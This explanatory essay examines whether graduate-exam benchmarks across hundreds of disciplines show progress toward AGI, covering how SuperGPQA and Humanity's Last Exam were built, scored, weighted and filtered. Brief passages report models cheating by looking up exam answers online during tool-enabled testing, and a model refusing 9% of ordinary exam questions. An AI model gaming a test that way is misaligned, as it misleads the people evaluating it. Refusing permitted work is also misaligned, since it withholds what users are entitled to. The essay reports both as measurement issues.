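# Graduate-exam benchmarks across hundreds of disciplines as evidence of progress toward artificial general intelligence

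## What are these exams, and what could they show about artificial general intelligence?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions. Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks consist of exam questions and are scored by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Early ones drew on high-school, college and professional tests. More recent ones contain graduate-level questions from dozens or hundreds of academic disciplines. Both the makers of these newer benchmarks and journalists cite the results in discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI with the breadth and depth of human cognitive ability.

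*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI compiled with nearly 1,000 expert contributors. One question is about a pair of small oval bones near a hummingbird's tail, each of which sits inside the sheet of tissue where a tail muscle attaches. The model must give the number of paired tendons the bone supports, which makes the answer easy to mark. Most biologists could not answer without looking it up. A model might answer correctly because it had read the right monograph, reasoned from the anatomy of other birds, or guessed a small number, and it would earn the same point in each case.

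### Why the exams kept changing

This line of benchmarks starts with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Models had beaten the human level on GLUE, a 2018 test of language understanding, within a year, and had essentially reached it on the harder SuperGLUE about a year after that test's release. Models were also being trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but hardly any test measured what they had learned from them. So students gathered 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online material, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The team chose multiple choice because free writing is hard to grade and there was no standard method for grading it. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, scored 43.9%, compared with 25%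 for guessing among four options. The team estimated expert accuracy at about 90%, partly by educated guess.

GPQA, which Rein and colleagues released in 2023, prioritizes difficulty over breadth. Its writers intended its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry to be "Google-proof". According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the relevant field answered 34% correctly after spending more than half an hour on each question with unrestricted web access. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the field got 65%.

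By then MMLU was also saturated, meaning that top scores were so close to the ceiling that the test no longer separated models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and a year later the leading models from several companies all scored 86% or 87%. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, suspected that four options left room for shortcuts, that most questions needed recall and little reasoning, and that errors in the answer key had lowered the ceiling. They removed easy questions, added harder ones and raised the number of options to as many as ten. GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 Turbo, which were one point apart on MMLU, scored nine points apart on the new test.

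Two more exams followed in early 2025, one meant to cover more fields and the other to be harder. *SuperGPQA* (2025) is a project of the open-source community M-A-P and ByteDance's Seed research group. Its team objected that existing exams kept to fields such as mathematics, physics and law and left out light industry, agriculture and service trades, so it wrote an exam for 285 subfields. ByteDance Seed's *Doubao (Seed) Team Launched SuperGPQA* (2025) puts the coverage of the older exams at fewer than 50 disciplines. That slightly undercounts MMLU, which has 57 subjects, though some of these are the same subject at two levels, such as high-school and professional psychology. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions that leading models had failed, collected because models had passed 90% on MMLU.

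A typical SuperGPQA question has about ten options. One question asks what determines how well the first stage of a three-amplifier circuit rejects a signal common to both inputs. According to the answer key reproduced in EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, the correct choice is the difference between two amplifiers' rejection ratios. Another option is the absolute value of that difference, so an engineer who understands the circuit could still lose the point.

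The benchmarks were replaced and enlarged because developers need tests that distinguish better models from worse ones. A test can do this well without showing how far the better model is from AGI.

### What counts as AGI

Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026) that artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition, and they add that companies tend to favour definitions that suit their own business. Four definitions matter most here, and an exam score means something different under each.

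Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of cognitive tasks, including learning new tasks, on which it maintains that performance. A "Competent AGI" matches the median skilled adult on most such tasks, and an "Expert AGI" matches the 90th percentile.

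A wide exam suits this definition fairly well, since it samples both breadth and depth. But accuracy is a percentage of questions and the levels are percentiles of people, so converting one into the other requires human results on the same questions. Morris and colleagues also want tasks that people value in real life, and suspect that open-ended, interactive ones will work better than traditional AI metrics. To show that a system is *not* an AGI at some level, they would look for tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Counting hummingbird tendons is not such a task, because most people can't do it either. The levels refer to skilled adults, so a defender of the exam could argue that systems should be compared with wood scientists on wood science. Even then, a system could fail many small fields and still qualify, because the definition requires only most tasks.

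*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...". It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, including memory, visual processing and speed. Another is general knowledge, meaning things most educated people have met, such as the aims of the Congress of Vienna. Exams also touch on mathematics and reasoning. The paper explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all well-educated people and specialised know-how of economic value, which is close to what SuperGPQA tests. Under this definition, a model could do badly in textile engineering and still be an AGI, because most well-educated adults would do badly too. Hostility toward exams is an unlikely reason for the exclusion, since Hendrycks led the work on MMLU and founded the Center for AI Safety, which co-produced Humanity's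 Last Exam.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. A person who plays chess well must have used a general ability to learn it, so their skill is evidence of that ability. The same inference doesn't hold for a machine, because its developers can produce the skill with training data. Chollet therefore concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task is itself acquiring skills across a broad range. On this view, an exam score is very weak evidence about intelligence until someone works out how much preparation went into it. Even a highly intelligent system could score low in wood science if it had read nothing about wood. Chollet proposes a set of abstract puzzles instead, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that such a test may end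 up measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that some parts of intelligence have no clear market price, and that legal or social reasons may keep a capable system from ever earning anything. Fletcher and Khan describe a related test from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, under which an AI passes for a given job if an employer hires it without realising it is an AI. Of the definitions, the economic one makes the strongest case for including niche fields in the exam, because farms and textile mills employ a great many people, and an AI that knows nothing about either will struggle to outperform humans at most paid work. However, an AI that can answer questions about a job may not be able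 to do it.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls an exam score a sign of progress toward AGI may have any of four claims in mind.

1. The necessity claim: an AGI would have to score well, so a low score shows that a model is not one.
2. The sufficiency claim: a high score shows that a model is an AGI.
3. The tracking claim: a rising score shows movement toward AGI.
4. The diagnosis claim: the fields where a model scores badly show which general abilities it lacks.

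Passing the written test for a driving licence, for example, is more or less necessary for driving competently, since a person who cannot recognise a stop sign should not be on the road. It is not sufficient, because somebody who has memorised the handbook may never have touched a steering wheel. The score tracks driving ability among ordinary learners, who study and practise in the same months, but a learner who only crams can raise their score without driving any better. The test is even less reliable for diagnosing weaknesses, because a string of wrong answers about parking might reflect either poor spatial judgement or a skipped chapter.

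One thing can also track another without being necessary for it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size rises with reading ability because both rise with age, but no child needs big feet to read. A benchmark score could similarly be a useful sign of general improvement as long as models improve in everything at once, but it would stop being one once a developer starts to train for the benchmark.

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) identifies several parts of it, two of which are especially relevant here. Content validity is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the thing being measured, and predictive validity is whether scores forecast later performance. Validity depends on the claim made about a score, so SuperGPQA could be a valid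 measure of graduate-level knowledge but a poor measure of general intelligence. As tests of AGI, exams have a problem with content validity at least. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten cognitive faculties and finds large gaps in what existing benchmarks cover, especially in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's grasp of its own thinking). Bean and colleagues also had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduce language-model benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

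### What the exam makers claim

The MMLU paper is mainly about diagnosis. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues recommended their test as "ideal for identifying a model's blind spots", and they investigated one in GPT-3. The model got 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects relied on mathematics or calculation. The team guessed that it picked up facts more readily than procedures. The scores alone did not show whether this was the cause, so they gave the model two prompts outside the exam. It correctly spelled out the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, but then completed (1 + 1) × 2 with the answer 3.

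Wang and colleagues offer MMLU-Pro mainly as a better way to track AI progress. They describe the goal of AI development as "expert-level intelligence", meaning performance at or above the top 10% of skilled adults over a diverse range of tasks.

Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) give the clearest account of what these exams could show in *MMMU*, a benchmark of about 11,500 college-level questions, nearly all with images. They took the term "Expert AGI" from Morris and colleagues and reasoned that, since it refers to skilled adults, the exams colleges use to assess such adults were a natural place to start. They write that MMMU is not a sufficient test for Expert AGI, because no direct mapping exists from a score to the 90th percentile of skilled adults and because an AGI should handle more than college exams. They do believe that strong performance is necessary. They also tested 90 college seniors,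 three per subject, who answered questions in their own subjects with textbooks open and scored between 76% and 89%. GPT-4V, the best model then available to the public, scored 56%. The seniors' scores provide a human baseline, though college seniors are only a rough stand-in for the top tenth of a profession.

Humanity's Last Exam gives a similar warning that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". The word "alone" leaves room for a high score to count as partial evidence. The paper reports a gap between models and human experts "on closed-ended academic questions", a claim the exam can support. The headline of Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) overstates what a high score would show by suggesting possible "first signs of AGI", while the text understates it by saying the exam's makers deny that a high score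 is in any way indicative of AGI. In the same article, Manuel Schottdorf, a neuroscientist who contributed a question, calls doing well on the exam necessary but not sufficient for "true intelligence".

SuperGPQA makes a bolder claim. Its abstract reports that DeepSeek-R1, the best model tested, scored 61.82%, and says this highlights "the considerable gap between current model capabilities and artificial general intelligence". ByteDance Seed's announcement calls it a "huge gap", but neither text defines AGI.

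That omission matters because inferring "not an AGI" from a low score depends on the necessity claim, which requires a pass mark. If the standard is one well-educated adult, who would be guessing in most of the 285 subfields with roughly one chance in ten of being right, DeepSeek-R1 had very probably passed already. If the standard is a panel with a specialist for every subfield, there may well be a gap, but only some definitions of AGI require a single system to match a panel. Calling the gap "considerable" also requires the tracking claim, because it treats the missing 38 points as a distance. Under the necessity claim alone, scores of 20% and 60% both mean that the model has not passed.

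## How was an exam covering 285 disciplines built, and what did it report?

Whether the 38 missing points are a considerable gap depends on where the questions came from and how they are combined into a total score. ByteDance Seed says nearly a hundred people worked on the exam for about half a year. The *SuperGPQA* team divided the work between experts, who had or were studying for a PhD, and annotators, who were undergraduates and master's students, mostly at leading Chinese universities such as Tsinghua and Peking.

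### From textbook to ten options

The first stage was finding questions. The team originally assigned this to the students, but experts rejected most of what they found as too easy or unreliable, and only 37% of the early questions passed review. After that, only experts chose sources, and they supplied a screenshot of each one so that reviewers could compare the finished question with the original.

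The experts preferred worked examples from textbooks, followed by calculation and reasoning problems with solutions from websites, and then ready-made multiple-choice questions. Their last choice was questions that had an answer but no solution, and an expert had to judge those answers correct. Exercise websites were a bad source because some of their answers were wrong and models appeared to have memorised the mistakes. The team also added questions from 15 existing datasets, including MMLU-Pro, whose coverage it had criticised as too narrow.

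In the second stage the students translated questions into English, added missing context (such as which country's law applies) and rewrote everything as multiple choice. Each question could have four to ten options, with more preferred. For calculations, the wrong options were based on common mistakes, such as sign or rounding errors. The team also used four language models, including ByteDance's own Doubao, to generate wrong options, and a student checked each one.

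Some questions combine several facts. One source question, which had four options, was about what happens to plants in the dark. The answer is etiolation, meaning they grow pale and spindly. The annotators turned this answer into a statement, added five others about forest ecology, and asked which of the six were correct, with ten combinations to choose from. Knowing about etiolation is therefore not enough to identify the correct combination.

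The third stage was inspection. The team used simple rules to catch formatting faults and near-duplicates. It then used language models to look for questions that needed a picture, lacked information, sat in the wrong subfield or used wording such as "which is most likely", where more than one option tends to be defensible. Finally, models answered the questions, and the team flagged those on which several models chose the same wrong option. Experts solved the flagged questions again with unrestricted web access, and reported spending more than half an hour on each. The team also removed some easy questions based on how often models got them right, which affects how to read later scores.

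The inspectors rejected a question about the heat capacity of an iron cube because it never gave the cube's mass. They also rejected one on how the philosopher W. D. Ross thought we learn our duties, because it did not explain Ross's background or theories. That seems too strict for a graduate ethics exam. In other cases the inspectors were too lenient. Their instructions describe options such as "all of the above" as inappropriate, yet the question about the three-amplifier circuit still has one as option B, where it can refer only to option A.

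### What the exam contains

The finished exam has 26,529 questions with an average of 9.67 options each, and 42.33% of the questions require calculation or formal reasoning. Every subfield has at least 50 questions, and dozens have exactly 50. The number of questions varies far more across the 13 disciplines.

| Discipline | Questions | Rated hard | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 9,838 | 4,210 | 63.69 |
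| Engineering | 7,892 | 2,458 | 63.10 |
| Medicine | 2,755 | 217 | 59.93 |
| Literature and arts | 1,676 | 12 | 52.45 |
| Economics | 873 | 47 | 66.09 |
| History | 674 | 3 | 55.19 |
| Law | 656 | 57 | 65.24 |
| Management | 501 | 6 | 57.09 |
| Agronomy | 485 | 7 | 54.43 |
| Education | 484 | 1 | 54.75 |
| Philosophy | 347 | 27 | 63.11 |
| Military science | 205 | 4 | 57.07 |
| Sociology | 143 | 1 | 67.13 |

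(One table in the *SuperGPQA* paper gives economics 314 questions, but the total only comes out right with 873.)

Science, engineering and medicine make up 77.2% of the questions. Science and engineering account for 6,668 of the 7,050 questions rated hard, or about 95%, while agronomy has seven and sociology has one. ByteDance Seed nevertheless described the difficulty as evenly distributed across disciplines in its announcement.

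The team began with a similar number of reference books for each subfield, but more of the science and engineering questions passed the checks. The team considers this a good fit for an exam of complex reasoning. That may be so, but it had set out to cover neglected subjects such as agriculture and light industry. Agronomy and the engineering fields that deal with farms, forests, food and textiles have 898 questions in total, compared with 2,845 for physics. If a model went from answering none of those 898 correctly to answering all of them correctly, its total score would rise by only 3.4 points.

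A question rated "hard" isn't necessarily hard for people, because annotators based the difficulty ratings partly on expert opinion and partly on how often models answered correctly. The paper's sample hard question is about how much of a 10-watt radio transmitter's power reaches a receiver 10 km away, which an engineer can calculate with one standard formula. The sample easy question consists of four statements about dance, including one that Korean court dance, by "temporal principles", does not belong to "secondary civilization". Its answer key also accepts a statement that the ballet Sylvia dates from the Paris Commune of 1871, although the ballet premiered in 1876.

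### What the models scored in February 2025

The team tested 51 models of three kinds. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, while chat models answer more directly. Base models have learned from text but have not been trained to follow instructions.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came first with 61.82%. OpenAI's o1 got 60.24%, as did DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a variant that DeepSeek trained by trial and error without first showing it example answers. The best chat model was Doubao 1.5 Pro with 55.09%, and GPT-4o scored 44.40%. DeepSeek-R1's scores across the 13 disciplines ranged from 52% in literature and arts to 67% in sociology.

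Reasoning models had their biggest advantage on the hard questions. GPT-4o dropped from 57% on easy questions to 24% on hard ones. At its highest setting, OpenAI's o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 53% on the easy questions and 56% on the hard ones. The team concludes that the hard questions mainly test reasoning, while the easy and medium ones mainly test knowledge. This fits the fact that nearly all the hard questions are in science and engineering, where most questions involve calculation.

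Changing the wording of the instructions made little difference to the scores. The team tried 24 versions on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and the standard deviation was 1.37 points for the smallest model and about 0.3 for the largest.

A more serious worry is how much the results depend on the choice of textbooks. A considerable share of the references are translations from Chinese, and the *SuperGPQA* team suspects that this is one reason Chinese models such as Qwen and Doubao did well. The list of subjects also leans towards Chinese topics, even though annotators were instructed to avoid regional bias. Traditional Chinese medicine has three subfields and 268 questions, nearly twice as many as sociology. Chinese literature has two subfields, French and Russian literature have one each, and English literature has none. Any advantage this gave Chinese models was uneven, since Doubao beat GPT-4o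 by almost 11 points overall but lost to it by almost ten in history.

The paper appeared later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. By then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score, 63.56%, and the revised abstract kept the sentence about a considerable gap, with the model and score updated. Scores have risen since, and a public *SuperGPQA* leaderboard lists Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at 71.6%.

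SuperGPQA has no human baseline like those for MMMU and GPQA, because the team compared models only with one another. DeepSeek-R1's score would be close to that of a panel of 285 specialists, each answering in their own subfield, if the panel scored 65% as specialists did on GPQA, but far below it if the panel scored 95%. The model scored 38 points below perfect, and nobody knows whether any panel of people would get a perfect score.

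### How the weighting changes the ranking

The headline figure counts every question equally, so science makes up 37% of it and sociology about 0.5%. *SuperGPQA* also reports averages by discipline, field and subfield. The discipline average is the mean of a model's accuracy scores in the 13 disciplines, and the other two are calculated the same way.

| Model | By question | By subfield | By field | By discipline |
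|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.82 | 62.61 | 61.23 | 59.95 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 60.24 | 61.62 | 60.95 | 60.99 |
| o3-mini (high) | 55.22 | 54.94 | 52.11 | 48.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.16 | 51.38 | 51.23 | 53.15 |

When all questions count equally, o3-mini outscores Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 55.22 to 48.16, but when all disciplines count equally, Claude leads by 53.15 to 48.32. Claude is ahead in nine of the 13 disciplines, by 18 points in sociology and 17 in history. But o3-mini is 17 points ahead in science, which has so many questions that it accounts for six of the seven points in o3-mini's question-weighted lead. First place also changes from DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-R1-Zero when the disciplines count equally.

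None of the four averages is a neutral choice. Someone who thinks of AGI as competence across a wide range of tasks has a reason to give small subjects more weight, and the average by subfield comes closest to the 285 disciplines in the title. Under OpenAI's economic definition, it would be natural to weight each subject by how much paid work it supports. Agronomy would then count for far more than group theory, but none of the four averages uses weights like these.

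If disciplines are weighted equally, sociology's 143 questions count as much as the 9,838 in science. One sociology question then carries about 69 times the weight of one science question, so a few lucky answers in sociology can shift a model's average.

The overall score also obscures some of the largest differences between good models. For each discipline, the team took the ten best models and compared the top three with the bottom three. The difference was 19 points in history and 11 in management. History makes up only 2.5% of the exam, so a model that knows very little of it can still do well overall.

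### How much of a score is guessing

The questions have 9.67 options on average, so blind guessing gets about 10.3% of them right. The smallest model tested, a version of Qwen2.5, did hardly better, scoring 10.77%.

There is a standard correction for this. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, with a chance *c* of being right each time. Then:

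accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*

*k* = (accuracy − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Correcting for guessing gives DeepSeek-R1 a score of (61.82 − 10.3) / (100 − 10.3), or about 57%. The correction is much larger on an exam with four options, such as MMLU, where it lowers GPT-3's 43.9% to about 25%. SuperGPQA's extra options therefore make its raw scores easier to interpret.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, but partial knowledge is very common. In the question about the radio transmitter, four of the ten options contain the right formula with different results, so somebody who remembers that formula but can't do the sum has a one-in-four chance. If a model could narrow down every question it didn't know to four options, a score of 61.82% would mean that it knew only about 49% of the answers.

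A model could even answer the radio question without knowing the formula. Every option states the received power and the path loss, and defines path loss as the power sent divided by the power received. Dividing the 10 watts sent by the received power gives the stated loss in only two of the ten options. Converting the loss to decibels rules out one of those, and the other is correct. A model that did this would get credit for a hard, graduate-level radio engineering question by checking arithmetic.

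### Why rankings of single subfields are weak evidence

A score in one subfield rests on far fewer questions than the total. If a model gets 60% on 50 questions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14

or about 14 points either way. A score of 60% is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of anything from 46% to 74%. For the whole exam the same formula gives a margin of about 0.6 points.

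This treats the 50 questions as a random sample of everything an examiner might reasonably ask about the subject. But they come from particular textbooks and websites, and questions from the same book tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

*SuperGPQA* lists the top five models for every subfield, and some of the rankings look odd. In refrigeration and cryogenic engineering, three questions separate first place from fifth. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model that scored 37.65% on the whole exam, probably got lucky when it placed first in weapon systems science, one question ahead of o1.

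Two models that take the same exam face the same easy and difficult questions, so comparing them question by question is better than checking whether their margins of error overlap. A *SuperGPQA* dataset hosted at Stanford allows this comparison because it records whether each of 49 models answered each question correctly. Even then, if only one of two models is right on ten of 50 questions and they do equally well on the other 40, one model has to win at least nine of those ten for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, which means a lead of at least 16 percentage points.

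Comparing one model's best and worst subfields is even riskier, because there are 285 to pick from. If a model had the same 62% chance of answering every question correctly, and each subfield had 50 questions, luck alone would produce a score of around 80% in its best subfield and little more than 40% in its worst. DeepSeek-R1 scored 82% in laser technology and 44% in physical education and training, which have 50 questions each. Some of that difference may well be real, but we can't tell how much from the two scores alone.

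Scores for whole disciplines are more reliable. Agronomy has 485 questions, which gives a margin of error of about four points, so DeepSeek-R1's 54% there is clearly lower than its 64% in science.

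## What do rising scores show when questions were chosen because models failed them?

GPT-4o scored 44% on SuperGPQA but only 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek-R1 scored 62% on SuperGPQA and 8.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, where it took only the questions without images. Treating the missing points as a distance from AGI therefore gives two very different distances for the same model. The scores differ mainly because the two teams chose their questions differently.

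### How the organisers picked questions

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to write questions that leading models could not reliably answer. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, they first tested each draft on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tested drafts without images on two smaller or earlier versions of o1. A question with a short written answer went on to human review only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go on even if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed.

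Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. In roughly four out of five attempts, the models did too well. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to improve the successful questions, which left about 6,000 for the organisers and expert reviewers to choose from.

The first preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes an exam of 3,000 questions. The organisers later removed some that contained errors or that a model with web search could easily look up. Scale AI says some of the replacements came from a backup pool. The public exam now has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics and 4% in engineering. The organisers also keep a private set, which lets them check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public questions.

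Adversarial filtering means keeping questions because current models answer them wrongly. SuperGPQA used a milder version, trimming easy questions but keeping thousands that models could answer.

### What filtering does to a score

Suppose a team writes 10,000 draft questions and the best available model solves 8,500 of them. The team discards those and makes an exam from the other 1,500, on which the model scores zero. A year later, a successor solves everything the old model solved plus 750 of the exam questions. The exam score has risen from zero to 50%, but accuracy on all 10,000 drafts has risen only from 85% to 92.5%.

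The exam score can rise even when nothing has improved. For example, the old model might always solve 8,000 of the draft questions, never solve 1,000, and have a 50% chance on each of the remaining 1,000. It would fail about 500 of that last group, so the exam would contain about 1,500 questions. If the old model took the exam, it would get about 250 right and score 17%. Another model could solve 750 exam questions but fail 750 of the drafts that the old model had solved, and it would score 50% without being better overall.

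| Model | Drafts solved, of 10,000 | Exam questions solved, of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, during filtering | 8,500 (85%) | 0 (0%) |
| Old model, second try | about 8,500 (85%) | about 250 (17%) |
| Different model, no better overall | 8,500 (85%) | 750 (50%) |
| Successor | 9,250 (92.5%) | 750 (50%) |

Humanity's Last Exam acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design, and it attributes the few correct answers from the models used to filter questions to noise. It also warns that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". The difference between GPT-4o's 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.1% is therefore very weak evidence of progress.

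Luck probably doesn't explain most of the low scores, though. DeepSeek-R1 wasn't used to filter the questions, and it was about as good as o1 on SuperGPQA. If the exam consisted largely of questions that o1 missed by bad luck, DeepSeek-R1 should have scored much higher than o1. It scored 8.5% and o1 scored 8.0%. The comparison is rough, since o1 also had to answer the questions with images, but it suggests that most of the questions were too hard for models of that generation.

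A low first score shows that there were many questions with definite answers that at least one expert could answer and the models couldn't. This counts against any claim that those models matched a panel of specialists. But the score doesn't show how far behind they were, because the organisers discarded most of the evidence of what the models could do.

The problem gets worse with a series of exams. If the team in the example filters its questions again using the successor, the new exam has 750 questions and the successor starts from zero. As long as people can still find questions that models fail, models will start near zero on an exam made this way however capable they are, so failure on the newest exam is no evidence that AGI is far away. The number of attempts needed to find a question that models fail might be better evidence. Humanity's Last Exam took between five and six attempts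 per question, and a team could repeat the exercise with the same kinds of writers and the same rules to see whether that number had gone up.

A steep rise in scores is better evidence than a low initial score, provided the rise is much larger than noise could produce. The successor in the example makes half as many mistakes on the drafts, which matters a great deal to someone who needs reliable answers. Describing this as a jump from 0% to 50% is misleading only if the reader takes it to mean that the model has covered half the distance to AGI.

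### Scores since 2025

The scores below are percentages on the original exam. Some testers let the model use tools such as web search and code, while others do not.

| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7 | – |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0 | – |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | – |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3 | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 53.0 |
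| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| By October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 |

The 2025 figures come from the exam's organisers. Anthropic (2026) published the result for Claude Opus 4.6, and a web page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives both figures for Claude Mythos Preview. The last row comes from DeepSeek's model card, as reported in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*.

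Tools added eight points for Claude Mythos Preview and 17 for DeepSeek's model, so a ranking that mixes scores with and without tools is close to useless. Such mixing is common. There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* puts Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 46.9%, and its column for test conditions doesn't mention tools for either. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes other rankings for also combining scores on the full exam with scores on only the questions without images.

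Web access also lets a model look up the answers. For Claude Mythos Preview, the testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model review the transcripts. They marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up on such a site. Anthropic lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three more cases of cheating.

Independent tests also show a large gain since 2025, though the numbers differ somewhat. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 scored 53% when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the exam, despite refusing 9% of the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

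SuperGPQA scores have risen much more slowly, by about ten points from DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen3.6 Plus. Qwen3.6 Plus isn't one of the strongest models of late 2026, so the full gain is probably larger. Even so, scores should rise more slowly on an exam that kept many questions models could already answer, because a model can only improve on the questions it was getting wrong.

### Which forecasts came true

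The 2025 preprint describes Humanity's Last Exam as designed to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind" and calls it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of that year. That forecast was roughly right but slightly early. The best 2025 result listed by There's An AI For That is 44.4%, from xAI's Grok 4 Heavy in July, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 50% with tools in February 2026.

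The prediction that Humanity's Last Exam would be the final exam has held up less well. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 describes it simply as "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark" and refers to it by its initials, HLE. By then, the organisers had announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version that researchers can move to once models approach the highest score that errors in the answer key allow.

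According to the *Nature* paper, models have often gone from near zero to near perfect on a benchmark within a short time. This hasn't yet happened with Humanity's Last Exam, but it has with other difficult tests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

### The replacement exam

Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped Humanity's Last Exam from its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, on 27 October 2026. It replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions from the same organisers. The company's only stated reason is that the new set is a "refined" version of the old one. It did not say the original was saturated, and the published scores suggest it wasn't.

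HLE-Diamond has 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies that models answer without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%. These scores don't belong in the table above because they come from a different exam. Claude Fable 5.1 scored seven points higher on HLE-Diamond than Claude Fable 5 did on the old exam, but those two scores alone don't show whether the model improved or the questions were easier.

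The equal split between knowledge and reasoning questions also affects the gap between models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but on the knowledge questions Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Claude therefore leads by four points overall. It would lead by eight if every question tested knowledge, and the two would tie if every question tested reasoning.

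Models of the same generation score much higher on questions chosen for the opposite reason. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were chosen because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising, and the five best models got between 96% and 98% right on a single try. Someone who saw only one set of results might think that models had nearly caught up with people (from this exam) or that they still had a third of the way to go (from HLE-Diamond).

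### Do rising scores track progress toward AGI?

The best argument for the tracking claim is that models have improved on many unrelated tests over the same period. Adversarial filtering can exaggerate the rise in scores on one exam, but it can't explain why the same models also improved on tests that other people built in other ways. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, besides its FrontierMath result, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in the tradition of Chollet's, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, it scored 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

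Independent tests of GPT-6 Astra were more mixed than the results its developer advertised. Artificial Analysis found that it gained six points on Humanity's Last Exam and also improved on factual recall and long office projects. But it got worse on a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and it lost two or three points on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reading long documents. Someone who looked only at Humanity's Last Exam would have missed that its overall score on the Intelligence Index was 61, the same as its predecessor's.

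Results over a longer period are much harder to dismiss than those from one release. In little more than a year, models went from 8% to more than 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, and they also improved at mathematics, programming and puzzles. This is good evidence of broad progress, but it is much harder to say how much, because testers keep changing the tests.

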